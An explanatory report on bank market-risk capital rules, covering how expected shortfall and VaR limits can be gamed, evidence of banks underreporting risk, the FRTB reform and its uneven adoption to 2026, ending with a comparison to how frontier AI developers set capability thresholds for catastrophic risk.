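| 30 | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| 50 | 5 | −5 | −1 |

VaR is negative in every row, so a VaR rule treats the contract as if it reduced the bank's risk. ES is positive in the first two rows but negative in the third, where the premium outweighs the billion-dollar payout in the average over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. This happens whenever the premium is more than 40 times the expected payout, since 40 is one divided by 2.5%. A trader who finds such a contract can sell it repeatedly, and each sale lowers the bank's ES.

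Armstrong and Brigo proved a general version of this result in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (2017). Their trader has limited liability and can lose at most a job and a reputation, so a bank loss of 10 billion dollars is hardly worse for the trader than a loss of 1 billion. They showed that if prices rise without limit relative to probability as events become rarer, this trader does equally well with or without an ES limit. The trade in their proof almost always earns a modest gain but loses an enormous amount in a tiny fraction of cases. VaR limits also fail, because they are weaker than ES limits at the same confidence level.

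The condition holds in the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices, but only for extremely rare events. If an investment's expected return above the interest rate is 0.4 times its volatility, a one-year contract costs more than 40 times its expected payout only if it insures against an event with a probability below one in a hundred billion billion. Nobody would buy insurance against an event that rare, or expect the bank to survive it and pay the claim.

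The follow-up, *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019), is more worrying because it uses market data. Armstrong and Brigo took options on the S&P 500 share index, allowed for the gap between buying and selling prices, and searched for portfolios that cost nothing, had no positive ES and could still make a profit. The result depended heavily on the probability model. Under two reasonable models with frequent large losses, such portfolios existed even when ES covered only the very worst outcomes. Under normally distributed returns, the trade would have required an implausibly profitable market.

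Both papers assume that the trader can buy or sell any amount at the same price. But selling more insurance pushes its price down, and buyers ask for collateral from a bank that has sold a lot of it, so a bank couldn't expand the trade forever. Even so, an ES limit can allow far too much risk without failing completely. In the second row of the table, a desk with an ES limit of $10 million could sell ten contracts and expose the bank to a loss of nearly $10 billion.

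The weakness arises because doubling every position doubles the measured risk, a property that the mathematicians of 1999 considered desirable. If a position's ES is negative, doubling it makes the ES more negative. Armstrong and Brigo recommend a limit that gives larger losses more than proportional weight, for example by squaring each loss before averaging, so that the loss on ten contracts counts a hundred times as much as the loss on one. They proved that such a limit restrains the trader in any market with a finite number of assets, unless the market offers a risk-free profit. However, this measure depends even more than ES on the rarest losses.

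A bank can also keep its ES constant while exposing its creditors to larger losses. Koch-Medina and Munari (2016), in *Unexpected shortfalls of Expected Shortfall*, found that a rule based on ES doesn't necessarily protect creditors much better than one based on VaR. Suppose a bank ends up 10 million dollars short of what it owes in the worst 1% of cases and has 10 million left over in the next-worst 1.5%. The ES of its final position is −2 million, so it passes a rule that requires an ES of zero or less. If the bank changes its trades so that it is 100 million short in the worst 1% of cases and has 70 million left over in the next 1.5%, its ES is still −2 million. But the creditors' loss in the worst 1% is now ten times as large, and the shareholders keep an extra 60 million in the next 1.5%.

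*Risk* reported a similar prediction in *Revised Basel III better reflects bank risk, research finds*. According to the article, the researcher Harald Kinateder found that the 2013 version of the rules matched banks' true risks better than earlier versions, but that banks could easily game it.

### Choosing a favourable model

The best-known case of a bank lowering its VaR by changing the model is JPMorgan's in 2012. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits, had built up a huge position in credit derivatives. In January, the office's VaR helped push the whole bank over its $125 million VaR limit. The chief executive approved a temporary increase in the limit, and at the end of the month the office switched to a new VaR model that one of its analysts had developed.

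According to the US Senate subcommittee that investigated the affair, the switch cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. That ended the breach, and the traders kept adding to the position. In May the bank returned to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) puts the eventual loss on the trades at about $6.2 billion.

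Some of the reduction came from a spreadsheet error. The bank's own investigation found that the spreadsheet divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. But people tend to check a number less carefully when it's the one they hoped for, and the office badly needed a lower VaR.

The limit was an internal one, but the same thing could happen to a capital requirement. Expected shortfall would not have prevented it, because halving the volatility estimate halves expected shortfall too. The newer attribution test would probably also have missed the spreadsheet error, since the test doesn't depend on the model's volatility forecast.

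Backtesting would have detected the understated VaR, but slowly. If a 99% VaR is half the correct size and results are normally distributed, losses exceed it on about 12% of days. The desk would exceed the current limit of 12 exceptions after roughly 106 trading days, or five months, and JPMorgan abandoned its new model sooner than that.

A bank can get a lower figure without a spreadsheet error because supervisors accept many different models. In January 2013 the Basel Committee reported that the capital large banks would need for the same diversified test portfolio ranged from about 13 million euros to about 34 million. Supervisors' different multipliers explained part of the gap, but much of it came from the banks' own modelling choices. Estimates of expected shortfall also varied widely in the 2014 trial.

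These differences show how much room a bank has to vary its risk estimate, but they don't prove that any bank cheated. Fifteen banks also disagreed in the Committee's 1994 test, when none of them had capital at stake. Danielsson and Zhou (2017) concluded that a bank can easily understate its VaR on purpose without breaking the rules. They also found ES less accurate than VaR in small samples, which would make a deliberate understatement of ES harder to distinguish from bad luck.

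In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova looked for signs that banks exploit their discretion over risk models. Using hand-collected details of banks' models, they found that reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the length of the price history. Banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative methods. This is better evidence of gaming than the spread in reported risk between banks, because honest disagreements about statistics shouldn't depend on how much equity a bank has.

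The new rules remove some of these choices, but banks still choose their simulation method, estimate correlations within each risk class and propose the reduced set of risk factors. The Committee has also set a minimum for the total capital requirement of banks that use models, which limits how much they can gain from these choices.

### Underreporting when capital is short

Banks gain most from understating risk just after they lose capital, because that is when raising more is most expensive. Begley and colleagues tested whether banks do this. Their main sample covers 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, with 497 quarterly observations of VaR and exceptions.

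A bank that is short of capital may report a lower VaR because it has actually reduced its risk, so exceptions are better evidence of underreporting than the level of VaR. If the bank reports its lower risk correctly, losses should still exceed VaR on 1% of days. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank's equity at the start of a quarter with its exceptions during that quarter, controlling for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter.

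When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, more than twice the average of 0.54. Begley and colleagues estimate that this increase corresponds to a VaR about 20% too low. That is plausible, since understating VaR by that much produces about 1.3 extra exceptions a quarter if results are normally distributed. In 2008 the average bank in the sample had a VaR-based capital charge of about $1.7 billion, so understating VaR by a fifth would have reduced that charge by more than $300 million.

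The effect was strongest in the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when accurate figures mattered most. A bank with equity one standard deviation lower had 4.35 more exceptions that quarter. The effect was also stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which had more capital to save, and at banks whose share price had recently fallen. When banks had less equity, their reported VaR also responded less to past market volatility, which suggests that they adjusted the volatility estimates in their models.

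A bad model could explain some of this without any deliberate understatement of risk. A bank that uses one may lose money unexpectedly, which reduces its equity, and then have more exceptions because the model is still bad. Begley and colleagues tried to rule this out using the penalty schedule, which gives a bank in the green zone more reason to avoid further exceptions than a bank that already expects to leave it. If banks respond to incentives, those just past the threshold should understate their risk more.

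They compared banks that had at most three exceptions in the previous three quarters, and so could expect to stay in the green zone, with banks that had four to eight. The first group averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter and the second 2.38. This is less convincing than it looks, because the second group had only 24 observations, against 392 in the first, and a bank with many past exceptions is more likely to have a bad model. When they kept only banks with two to seven past exceptions, the gap was almost as large, 0.50 against 2.48, but that doesn't remove the problem.

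Low equity also mattered more for the banks past the threshold. Bad models alone are a less likely explanation for this result, but it was on the edge of statistical significance. Overall, the evidence makes deliberate underreporting likely. The 20% estimate is much less certain, because it depends on the assumption that low equity didn't coincide with worse models.

The rules discourage underreporting by raising the multiplier for banks with too many exceptions, but this is a weak deterrent. Suppose a bank understates both its VaR and its ES by a fifth. Over a year, it should have about eight exceptions, which raise its multiplier from 1.5 to 1.88. Its requirement is then 0.8 × 1.88, or about 1.5, times the correct ES, which is what an honest bank would have to hold. The bank therefore saves capital until the exceptions accumulate, and then its requirement rises to about the correct level.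 The formula itself barely penalizes underreporting, though supervisors can also investigate the model or withdraw permission to use it.

Under the new rules, a bank could also understate only the stressed ES without causing more exceptions, for example by proposing a convenient set of risk factors for the stress period. Researchers cannot yet tell whether banks do this, because too few banks calculate their requirements this way.

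### Moving positions and redrawing desks

The same position can require very different amounts of capital in the trading book and the banking book. Under the 1988 agreement, a bank needed 8 million dollars of capital for a 100 million dollar loan to an ordinary company. The bank could instead buy a bond of the same size from that company and put it in the trading book. If the standard deviation of the bond's daily price changes was 0.2%, the ten-day 99% VaR was about 1.5 million dollars, and the basic charge was three times that, or about 4.4 million. The ten-day VaR barely reflected the risk of default. Extra charges for the risk of individual issuers reduced the advantage but did not always remove it.

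Banks had an incentive to hold positions in the trading book until the 2009 rules raised its capital charges. Some positions then required less capital in the banking book, so the incentive reversed. To move a position either way, a bank only had to claim a different intention for it, which a supervisor could hardly disprove.

For the same reason, it is hard to measure how often banks moved positions to save capital. Trading book losses in the crisis included losses on positions that banks could not sell, but a bank would have reported the same losses whether it had put those positions there to save capital or because it hoped to sell them.

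The Committee's new rules rely less on a bank's intentions. They list instruments that a bank must normally put in one book or the other, and they allow it to move a position later only in exceptional circumstances and with its supervisor's approval. If a move reduces the capital requirement, the bank must hold the difference as additional capital. This removes most of the gain from moving an existing position, although a bank can still design a new one to fit the book with the lower capital requirement.

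Approving models desk by desk creates another boundary, the one between desks, and banks draw it themselves. The well-hedged desk in the previous section failed the attribution test because its model's errors were as large as its results. Suppose the bank merges it with a desk whose results have a standard deviation of $10 million and whose model errors have a standard deviation of $1 million, and that the results and errors of both desks are all independent. The merged desk has a correlation of about 0.97 and passes easily. The model for the first desk's positions is as bad as before, but the bank is now allowed to use it to set capital.

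A bank could do the opposite with positions that need less capital under the standardised approach, by grouping them in a desk that is likely to fail. The use of either tactic is a prediction, because few banks have faced these tests with capital at stake. The Committee requires each desk to have a clear business strategy, a head trader and its own risk reporting, and supervisors must approve how a bank defines its desks. These rules should prevent mergers of dissimilar desks, such as a currency desk and a corporate bond desk. Supervisors will find it harder to refuse a merger of two desks that trade similar products when the bank can give a good business reason.

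## Risks that cannot be modelled and the retreat from internal models

A bank can estimate how far a price might move only if it has seen that price move before, and some instruments in a trading book trade so rarely that the bank has very little price data. The 2009 rules let banks model the risk of these instruments anyway. The current rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), exclude that risk from the expected shortfall (ES) calculation and give it a separate capital charge. That charge has helped to deter most banks from using internal models, so very few will use the ES calculation that the reform introduced.

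### Which risks a bank may model

The Basel Committee lets a bank model a risk factor if it can find at least four real prices for it in every 90-day period, or at least 100 over the previous twelve months. A real price comes from an actual trade or a firm quote, and the bank can count only one a day. A risk factor that meets neither condition is non-modellable.

The 2016 version of the test was stricter and allowed no gap of more than 30 days between prices. It excluded some risk factors that banks could reasonably model, such as the prices of agricultural commodities, which can trade little for long periods. Under the current test, a crop contract that trades every day for five months passes even if nobody trades it for the rest of the year, because five months provide about 105 prices.

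Rarely traded instruments can still pass or fail the test by luck. Suppose a bond trades at random, on average six times in 90 days. The chance of fewer than four trades in a given 90-day period is about 15%, and the chance of this happening in at least one of four successive periods is about 48%. Banks repeat the test every quarter, so the bond could move in and out of the model even though its market hasn't changed.

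The test also measures only how often an instrument trades now, so a popular new security can pass without having been through a crisis. The bank then has to use older risk factors to estimate how the security would behave under stress, with the scaling method described in the section on calibration.

### The charge for risks outside the model

For each non-modellable risk factor, the bank must calculate its loss in a stress scenario. The Basel Committee requires the scenario to be at least as cautious as the ES calculation, which means a 97.5% confidence level and a period of market stress. The bank must assume that selling or hedging would take 20 days, or the risk factor's liquidity horizon if that is longer.

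The bank then combines these losses. It can treat some risks that are specific to a single company as independent, if it can show its supervisor that this is appropriate. For the rest, with $\mathrm{SES}_k$ as the stressed loss from risk factor $k$, the charge is

$$\mathrm{SES}=\sqrt{\Bigl(\rho\sum_k \mathrm{SES}_k\Bigr)^2+(1-\rho^2)\sum_k \mathrm{SES}_k^2},\qquad \rho=0.6$$

Ten risk factors with a stressed loss of 10 million dollars each require about 65 million dollars of capital. This charge never falls below 60% of the summed losses, however many risk factors a bank has. The 2016 version added up the losses, which gave 100 million, while treating them as independent would give 32 million.

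The bank adds the result to its ES charge with no allowance for diversification between the two, which makes non-modellable risks so expensive. Suppose a bank that trades only shares has an ES of 100 million dollars and takes on an independent risk with an ES of 10 million. If the new risk is modellable and both are normally distributed, the bank's ES rises to $\sqrt{100^2+10^2}\approx 100.5$ million. After the multiplier of 1.5, the new risk adds about 0.75 million to the requirement. If the risk is non-modellable, it adds the full 10 million, about 13 times as much, even though the multiplier doesn't apply.

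The treatment of non-modellable risks can also raise the capital required for hedged positions. A bank may own a rarely traded bond and hedge it by selling short a heavily traded bond from the same company. If the first bond's credit spread is non-modellable, the ES calculation covers only the short position and the stress charge covers only the bond the bank owns. The bank then needs capital for both, even though their gains and losses largely cancel out.

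### The maximum possible loss

The bank proposes the stress scenario, and its supervisor can reject it. If the bank can't come up with an acceptable one, the Basel Committee requires it to use "the maximum possible loss".

This rule ignores probability. The position in the first section that loses 1,000 with probability 0.9% has a VaR of zero, an ES of 360 and a maximum loss of 1,000. If the probability falls to 0.01%, the ES falls to 4, but the maximum loss is still 1,000. The maximum loss on a bond the bank owns is the bond's whole value, and the maximum loss on insurance it has sold is the full payout.

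A maximum-loss rule would also stop the trade that Armstrong and Brigo used to defeat an ES limit. In that trade, a bank sells insurance against a very unlikely disaster for a premium high enough to make the contract's ES negative. Under the rule, each contract with a $1 billion payout would add nearly $1 billion to the charge.

Missing evidence counts against the bank for risks that cannot be modelled, whereas in most of the ES calculation it works in the bank's favour, because a rare loss that doesn't appear in the data adds nothing to the estimate. The bank can reduce the charge for these risks by finding more prices, designing a better scenario or selling the position, and each of these would also help its supervisor.

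Some positions, however, have no maximum loss. A bank that has sold a share short loses more the higher the price goes, and the Basel rule gives no figure for that case. The rule also requires only that a scenario be as cautious as ES, so much depends on the supervisor's judgement of what is acceptable. A supervisor may prefer to accept a weak scenario rather than demand capital equal to the whole value of a position.

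### A fallback that supervisors can use

A desk without permission to use an internal model has to use the standardised approach. Supervisors had hesitated to impose the crude earlier version, so the Committee rebuilt it as a "credible fallback".

The main part of the new formula works like a simple stress test. For each risk factor on the Committee's list, the bank calculates how much its positions would gain or lose from a small movement, such as a hundredth of a percentage point in interest rates. It multiplies this sensitivity by a fixed risk weight that represents a stressed market. It then combines the results using correlations that the Committee also prescribes. Options need extra calculations for changes in volatility and for the additional losses from large price moves.

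A fixed correlation can be cautious for one bank and lenient for another, so each bank calculates its total three times, with high, medium and low correlations, and uses the highest result. Suppose a bank owns 10 million dollars of one company's shares and has sold short 10 million dollars of another's. Suppose also that the risk weight is 30% and the three correlations are 40%, 50% and 60%.

| Correlation | One position bought, one sold short | Both bought |
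|---|---:|---:|
| 40% | 3.3 million | 5.0 million |
| 50% | 3.0 million | 5.2 million |
| 60% | 2.7 million | 5.4 million |

The low correlation sets the hedged bank's requirement at 3.3 million and the high correlation sets the unhedged bank's at 5.4 million, so neither bank benefits from a convenient assumption.

Two other charges complete the formula. One covers defaults and depends on credit ratings. The other, the residual risk add-on, covers risks the rest of the formula misses. It is 1% of the contract's face value for unusual underlying risks, such as the weather, and 0.1% for other complex instruments.

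This add-on weakens the maximum-loss rule. Suppose a bank has sold protection against bad weather with a face value and maximum payout of $1 billion. If the desk uses an internal model and the supervisor rejects the bank's scenario, the charge for the weather risk is $1 billion. If the bank leaves the desk on the standardised approach, the add-on is $10 million. The maximum-loss rule, the harshest in the framework, therefore applies only to desks that banks have chosen to model.

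The new formula still makes it easier to withdraw a model, especially now that supervisors approve models desk by desk. Suppose a bank has 20 desks, each needing 5 million dollars of capital with a model and 8 million without one. Ignoring diversification, moving one desk to the standardised approach raises the bank's requirement from 100 million to 103 million. Under the old rules, the supervisor had to move the whole bank, which would have raised the requirement to 160 million. Banks are more likely to take the threat of withdrawal seriously if carrying it out doesn't endanger them.

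Moving to a standard model can still be costly. *Citi underestimated risky assets by US$35 billion after incorrectly recording trades*, in The Business Times, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that a UK unit of Citigroup had used an internal model for types of trade that regulators had not approved it for. The unit's risk-weighted assets rose sharply once it recorded the trades using a standard model. Citigroup confirmed that it had found a modelling problem and put more capital into the subsidiary. The article doesn't identify the model as one for market risk, but the increase shows how much a bank's risk-weighted assets can depend on which model it uses.

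### The output floor

The standardised approach also limits how much capital a bank can save by using fully approved models. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standardised approaches would give, according to Grant Thornton's *Regulatory Update*. The floor limits the damage from a model that is too optimistic, whether by accident or by design.

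Because the floor covers the whole bank, including its loans, it can cancel the capital saving from a trading model. Suppose the standardised approaches give a bank risk-weighted assets of 400 billion dollars, of which 20 billion come from market risk. The floor is then 290 billion. If the bank's credit and other models reduce everything except market risk to 270 billion, the total is 290 billion, which is already at the floor. An internal model that cut market risk from 20 billion to 12 billion would reduce the total to 282 billion, but the floor would raise it back to 290 billion.

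A bank that uses a model also can't avoid the cost of the standardised calculation, because it needs both figures to find out where the floor is. Grant Thornton makes this point about banks that model their credit risk.

### Start dates

The reform was due to start in January 2019. In December 2017, the Basel Committee's governing body moved the date to January 2022. After the pandemic began, its members agreed to delay the start again, to January 2023. Many of them missed that date.

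| Jurisdiction | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Canada, Japan, Switzerland | In force |
| European Union | Starts in January 2027, with temporary relief planned until the end of 2029 |
| United Kingdom | Standardised approach from 2027, internal models from 2028 |
| India | Simplified standardised approach from April 2027 |
| United States | Proposed in March 2026, with no start date |

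According to Maheshwari & Co.'s *RBI Issues Directions On Minimum Capital Requirements For Market Risk* (2026), all commercial banks in India will use the simplified standardised approach. This is the simplest option, and the Committee designed it for banks with small or simple trading books. It keeps the old formula but raises the charges, which for shares are 3.5 times as high.

The US delay matters most to other countries, because American banks are such large competitors in trading. US regulators first proposed their version in 2023, but it failed after opposition from Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's governors, as Mondaq's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms To Capital Requirements* (2026) recounts. They issued a new proposal on 19 March 2026. Its market risk rules would apply to the largest and most international banks, and to others whose trading assets and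 liabilities reach $5 billion or 10% of total assets.

The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one for the new proposals, with Governor Michael Barr against. Together, the proposals would reduce the highest-quality capital required of the largest banks by 4.8%, according to the staff estimate in ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of risk, not just trading.

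The proposal left out a start date. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that a bank's risk team will struggle to get money for a project with no deadline. In June, industry groups asked for a start no earlier than 2028. In November the Federal Reserve told a court that the rules were still pending, and around the start of December its vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, told a House committee that she expected to complete them shortly (Capital's *Fed, banka sermayesi kurallarını yakında nihai hale getirmeyi planlıyor*). More than ten years after the Basel Committee proposed ES, the largest trading banks in the world still had no date for using it.

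### What applies in the European Union from January 2027

On 4 June 2026 the European Commission adopted an act that some headlines described as a three-year delay. One was *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years* (Avcioglu, 2026). AFME (2026), the trade association for Europe's large financial firms, also used "delaying" in its headline, but in the statement itself it welcomed a start on 1 January 2027.

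The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains that the Commission had already postponed the new rules from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027, and had no power to postpone them again. The rules therefore start on 1 January 2027, but the act relaxes them until 31 December 2029. The table lists the changes that matter most for internal models and the formula that replaces them.

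| Subject | Basel rule | EU rule until the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices needed to model a risk factor | 4 in every 90 days, or 100 a year | 2 a year, usually with a longer liquidity horizon |
| Desk that badly fails the attribution test | Moves to the standardised approach | Keeps its model |
| Chance that a highly rated government defaults, in the default risk model | At least 0.03% a year | Zero |
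| How often banks calculate ES | Daily | Weekly, if the bank chooses |
| Main part of the standardised approach | Full charge | 90% of the charge |

The most important measure is a multiplier for any bank whose market risk requirement would rise under the new rules. The bank divides its requirement under the old rules by its requirement under the new ones, and multiplies the new requirement by the result. If the old rules require 200 million euros and the new ones 260 million, the multiplier is 200/260, or about 0.77, and its requirement stays at 200 million. The bank recalculates the multiplier every three months.

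The new requirement cancels out of this calculation, except for changes between recalculations. A bank that uses the multiplier has to carry out the new calculation, but the old one still determines its capital. If the bank had an internal model under the old rules, the old calculation is based on VaR and stressed VaR. The headlines were therefore nearly right about capital, although they had the wrong start date.

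The multiplier can also cancel a rise in a bank's requirement, but it doesn't reverse a fall. If every eligible bank uses it, EU banks as a group can't need more capital for market risk than under the 2009 rules, and they will need less if even one bank's requirement falls.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents EU governments, can object to the act within three months, or six if they ask for an extension (Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts delegated regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026)). In August the European Banking Authority (EBA), which helps write the EU's banking rules, still described the act as under scrutiny in *3rd FRTB DA Technical issues and Supervisory Benchmarking* (2026). An objection would remove the relief but not change the start date, because a separate law sets it.

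In August 2026 the EBA also advised supervisors not to prioritise enforcing the new boundary between the trading book and the banking book, so that banks don't have to work with two definitions of the trading book at once. A&O Shearman's *EBA no action letter and technical considerations to support implementation* adds that even banks that don't use the multiplier can then base their requirement on the old boundary. That boundary still relies on the bank's stated intention to trade.

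### Modelling with two prices a year

The EU's change to the price test replaces a sharp cut-off with a gradual penalty. If a risk factor has at least two prices in the year but fails the normal test, the bank can include it in the ES calculation with a liquidity horizon of 250 days divided by the number of prices. The bank rounds this up to the next standard horizon and can't use a shorter horizon than the risk factor would normally have. With five prices, the result is 50 days, which becomes 60. With two, it is 125 days, which exceeds the longest standard horizon of 120, so banks will presumably use 120.

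In the earlier example, an independent risk with an ES of 10 million added 0.75 million to the requirement if it was modellable and 10 million if it wasn't. Suppose its normal horizon is 20 days, all the bank's other risks have a 10-day horizon, and the bank finds only five prices. Tripling the horizon to 60 days raises the risk's own ES to about 17 million and its contribution to the requirement to about 2.2 million. The bank still needs more capital when it has fewer prices, but the risk's contribution rises about threefold instead of thirteenfold.

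This is a sensible way to remove the jump, but a bank can learn almost nothing about a market's volatility from two prices a year, so it has to take the rest of its data from similar instruments. A longer horizon allows for the difficulty of selling a rarely traded instrument, but it doesn't make up for the missing data. If the similar instruments are much less volatile than the actual one, the bank can triple the horizon and still underestimate the risk.

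### Why so few banks want to use models

The Committee's 2014 trial of the draft rules included 41 banks. A decade later, *Study finds just 10 banks plan to apply for FRTB models*, an article on research by ISDA and the consultancy EY, reported that at least ten banks worldwide would seek permission to use internal models. *Why FRTB models are on the edge of extinction* identified only four that were applying. These counts measure different things, since a bank may plan to apply without announcing it, but both are very low for an approach the Committee had expected to be central to the reform.

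In the European Union, three banks have asked for permission to use internal models: BNP Paribas, Deutsche Bank and Intesa Sanpaolo (*Revealed*). Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already subject to the new rules, both chose the standardised approach instead (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*).

The European Commission attributes much of the retreat from internal models to non-modellable risk factors, which banks describe as a key obstacle. A bank can get more risk factors to qualify as modellable by buying price data from a company that collects trades across the market. But the Commission describes a vicious circle in which so few banks use internal models that data companies have had little reason to develop such services, and without the data, models remain expensive.

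The attribution test also deters banks from using internal models. The Commission found that desks had difficulty passing it even when their models might not be at fault. The well-hedged desk in the section on testing is an example. A bank could spend years building a model for such a desk and then lose permission to use it.

The possible savings are also small for many banks. In the Committee's 2019 estimate, market risk made up 5.3% of risk-weighted assets under the new rules. If a model reduced a typical bank's market risk requirement by a fifth, the bank's total requirement would fall by about 1%, or not at all if the output floor applied. A bank gains less from a model when the standardised approach tracks risk more closely, so the Committee's work to make that approach a credible fallback probably contributed to the retreat. Banks with very large trading businesses have more to gain,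 which may explain why BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank are among the few to apply.

Regulators have tried to reverse the decline, so far without much success. Bautzer (2026) reported in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the EU's temporary relief had done little to encourage banks to use the internal models approach (IMA). That isn't surprising, since a bank would have to invest in a model without knowing which rules will apply in 2030. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has proposed a looser treatment of non-modellable risk factors, partly to encourage more banks to apply to use models (Pithia and Lagan, *FRTB regulation*). In November 2026, risk managers still expected model use to increase only slightly, and only on certain desks (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

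At most banks, then, ES will influence capital only indirectly. The Committee set the risk weights in the standardised approach to be consistent with the internal models approach, but a bank that uses the standardised approach never calculates ES. This is safer in some ways, because the bank can't choose a convenient model and its supervisor doesn't have to check one with six tail losses a year. But it also makes the Committee's own mistakes matter more. If a risk weight is too low, every bank using the standardised approach has a reason to buy the same underpriced risk, and they may all have to sell it at the same time.

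### The level playing field

The Commission argues for relief on the grounds that trading business crosses borders easily. A bank that needs less capital for a trade can offer a better price, so customers may move to American banks if European banks face the new requirements first. The Commission also points out that the reform was based on the assumption that all the main jurisdictions would adopt the same rules at about the same time.

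This argument has some force even for someone who cares only about safety. Moving a trade from a bank with plenty of capital to one with less makes the first bank safer but not the financial system. The Commission had also already waited two years for other countries before it chose to start with relief.

But every regulator can make the same argument. The Commission relaxed its rules where other jurisdictions had departed from the Basel standard or were "extremely likely" to do so. A US proposal had therefore helped to weaken Europe's rules before it was final. Devasabai (2026) reports in *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* that British officials were reviewing the US and EU proposals before completing their own rules for internal models. Wood found that Bank of Montreal and UBS hoped their regulators would follow the softer US rules. The Basel Committee exists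 partly to prevent this kind of competition, but it can't force its members to apply what they have agreed.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, sued the Federal Reserve and accused Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to shape the proposed rules. The Federal Reserve asked the judge to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were not final (Perera (2026), in *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

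The Commission has replied to the charge of weakening the standard by saying that its measures are temporary and that it remains committed to the Basel rules. But Wilkes (2026), in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, reported in May that it was planning permanent changes to keep up with the United States before it had adopted the temporary ones. Some of the relief may still expire. By December the Commission was likely to drop the 10% discount on the standardised approach from its final reforms, according to Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, while dealers were asking for a new allowance for diversification between asset classes.

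## How limits on AI catastrophe are set now

Banks' risk limits come from an international committee, even if countries apply them unevenly. Frontier AI has no such committee, and developers have mostly written their own limits. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues note that the promise let each company choose what to measure, such as a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk or the safeguards in place.

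The table lists the main kinds of limit that developers use or researchers have proposed.

| Kind of limit | What it limits | Who measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | What the model can do, but neither the probability nor the severity of harm | The developer |
| Acceptance criteria under the EU's code | Whatever the developer's criteria cover, which can include both | The developer |
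| Marginal risk | The increase in probability or severity over a baseline | The developer, which usually also picks the baseline |
| Numerical risk threshold | The probability of harm of a stated severity | The developer, preferably with a regulator checking |

### Capability thresholds in developers' frameworks

A capability threshold is a limit defined by what an AI system can do, used as a stand-in for risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in three areas, which The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. The framework has two levels, High and the more dangerous Critical, and OpenAI must secure a model that reaches High before deploying it.

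Some of the evidence comes from capture-the-flag exercises, which test how well a model can break into practice systems. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Hacking ability was growing fast. But the scores don't show how many criminals would use this ability or how well their targets would defend themselves, so nobody can use them to work out the probability or severity of harm.

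Developers also attach different consequences to their thresholds. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Meta stops a release or further development when a model reaches a threshold, while Anthropic and OpenAI tie each threshold to safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in 2025, the company could deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

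Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. According to Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), the new version replaced the earlier commitments to pause with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set goals for safety work, and Risk Reports. The version that took effect on 8 July (Anthropic, 2026) provides for outside experts to review these reports. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, has had the power to request a review and approve the reviewers, according to the company's list of changes.

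A Risk Report can cover how likely and how severe a harm would be, which a capability threshold leaves out. But a company loses much of the benefit of a limit fixed in advance if it decides whether to accept a risk only after assessing it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi considers flexibility the basic design principle of the policy's new version, and objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

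### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

In December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capabilities, the level above High, in a forthcoming model called Astra. It based this on several days of internal evaluations and on experts' assessments.

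OpenAI called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), but it was already strengthening its monitoring and containment at every stage of training. On 1 September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. The company began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

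The threshold led OpenAI to warn the public before the release and to restrict the model. OpenAI also acted before it had proof, so missing evidence counted against the model, as it does under the Basel Committee's rule for risks that banks cannot model. But even though the model reached the highest level, OpenAI released it with restrictions less than a month after the first warning, and OpenAI itself judged those restrictions sufficient. An outsider also cannot tell from the Critical label whether the restricted model has a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a million chance of contributing to a severe attack.

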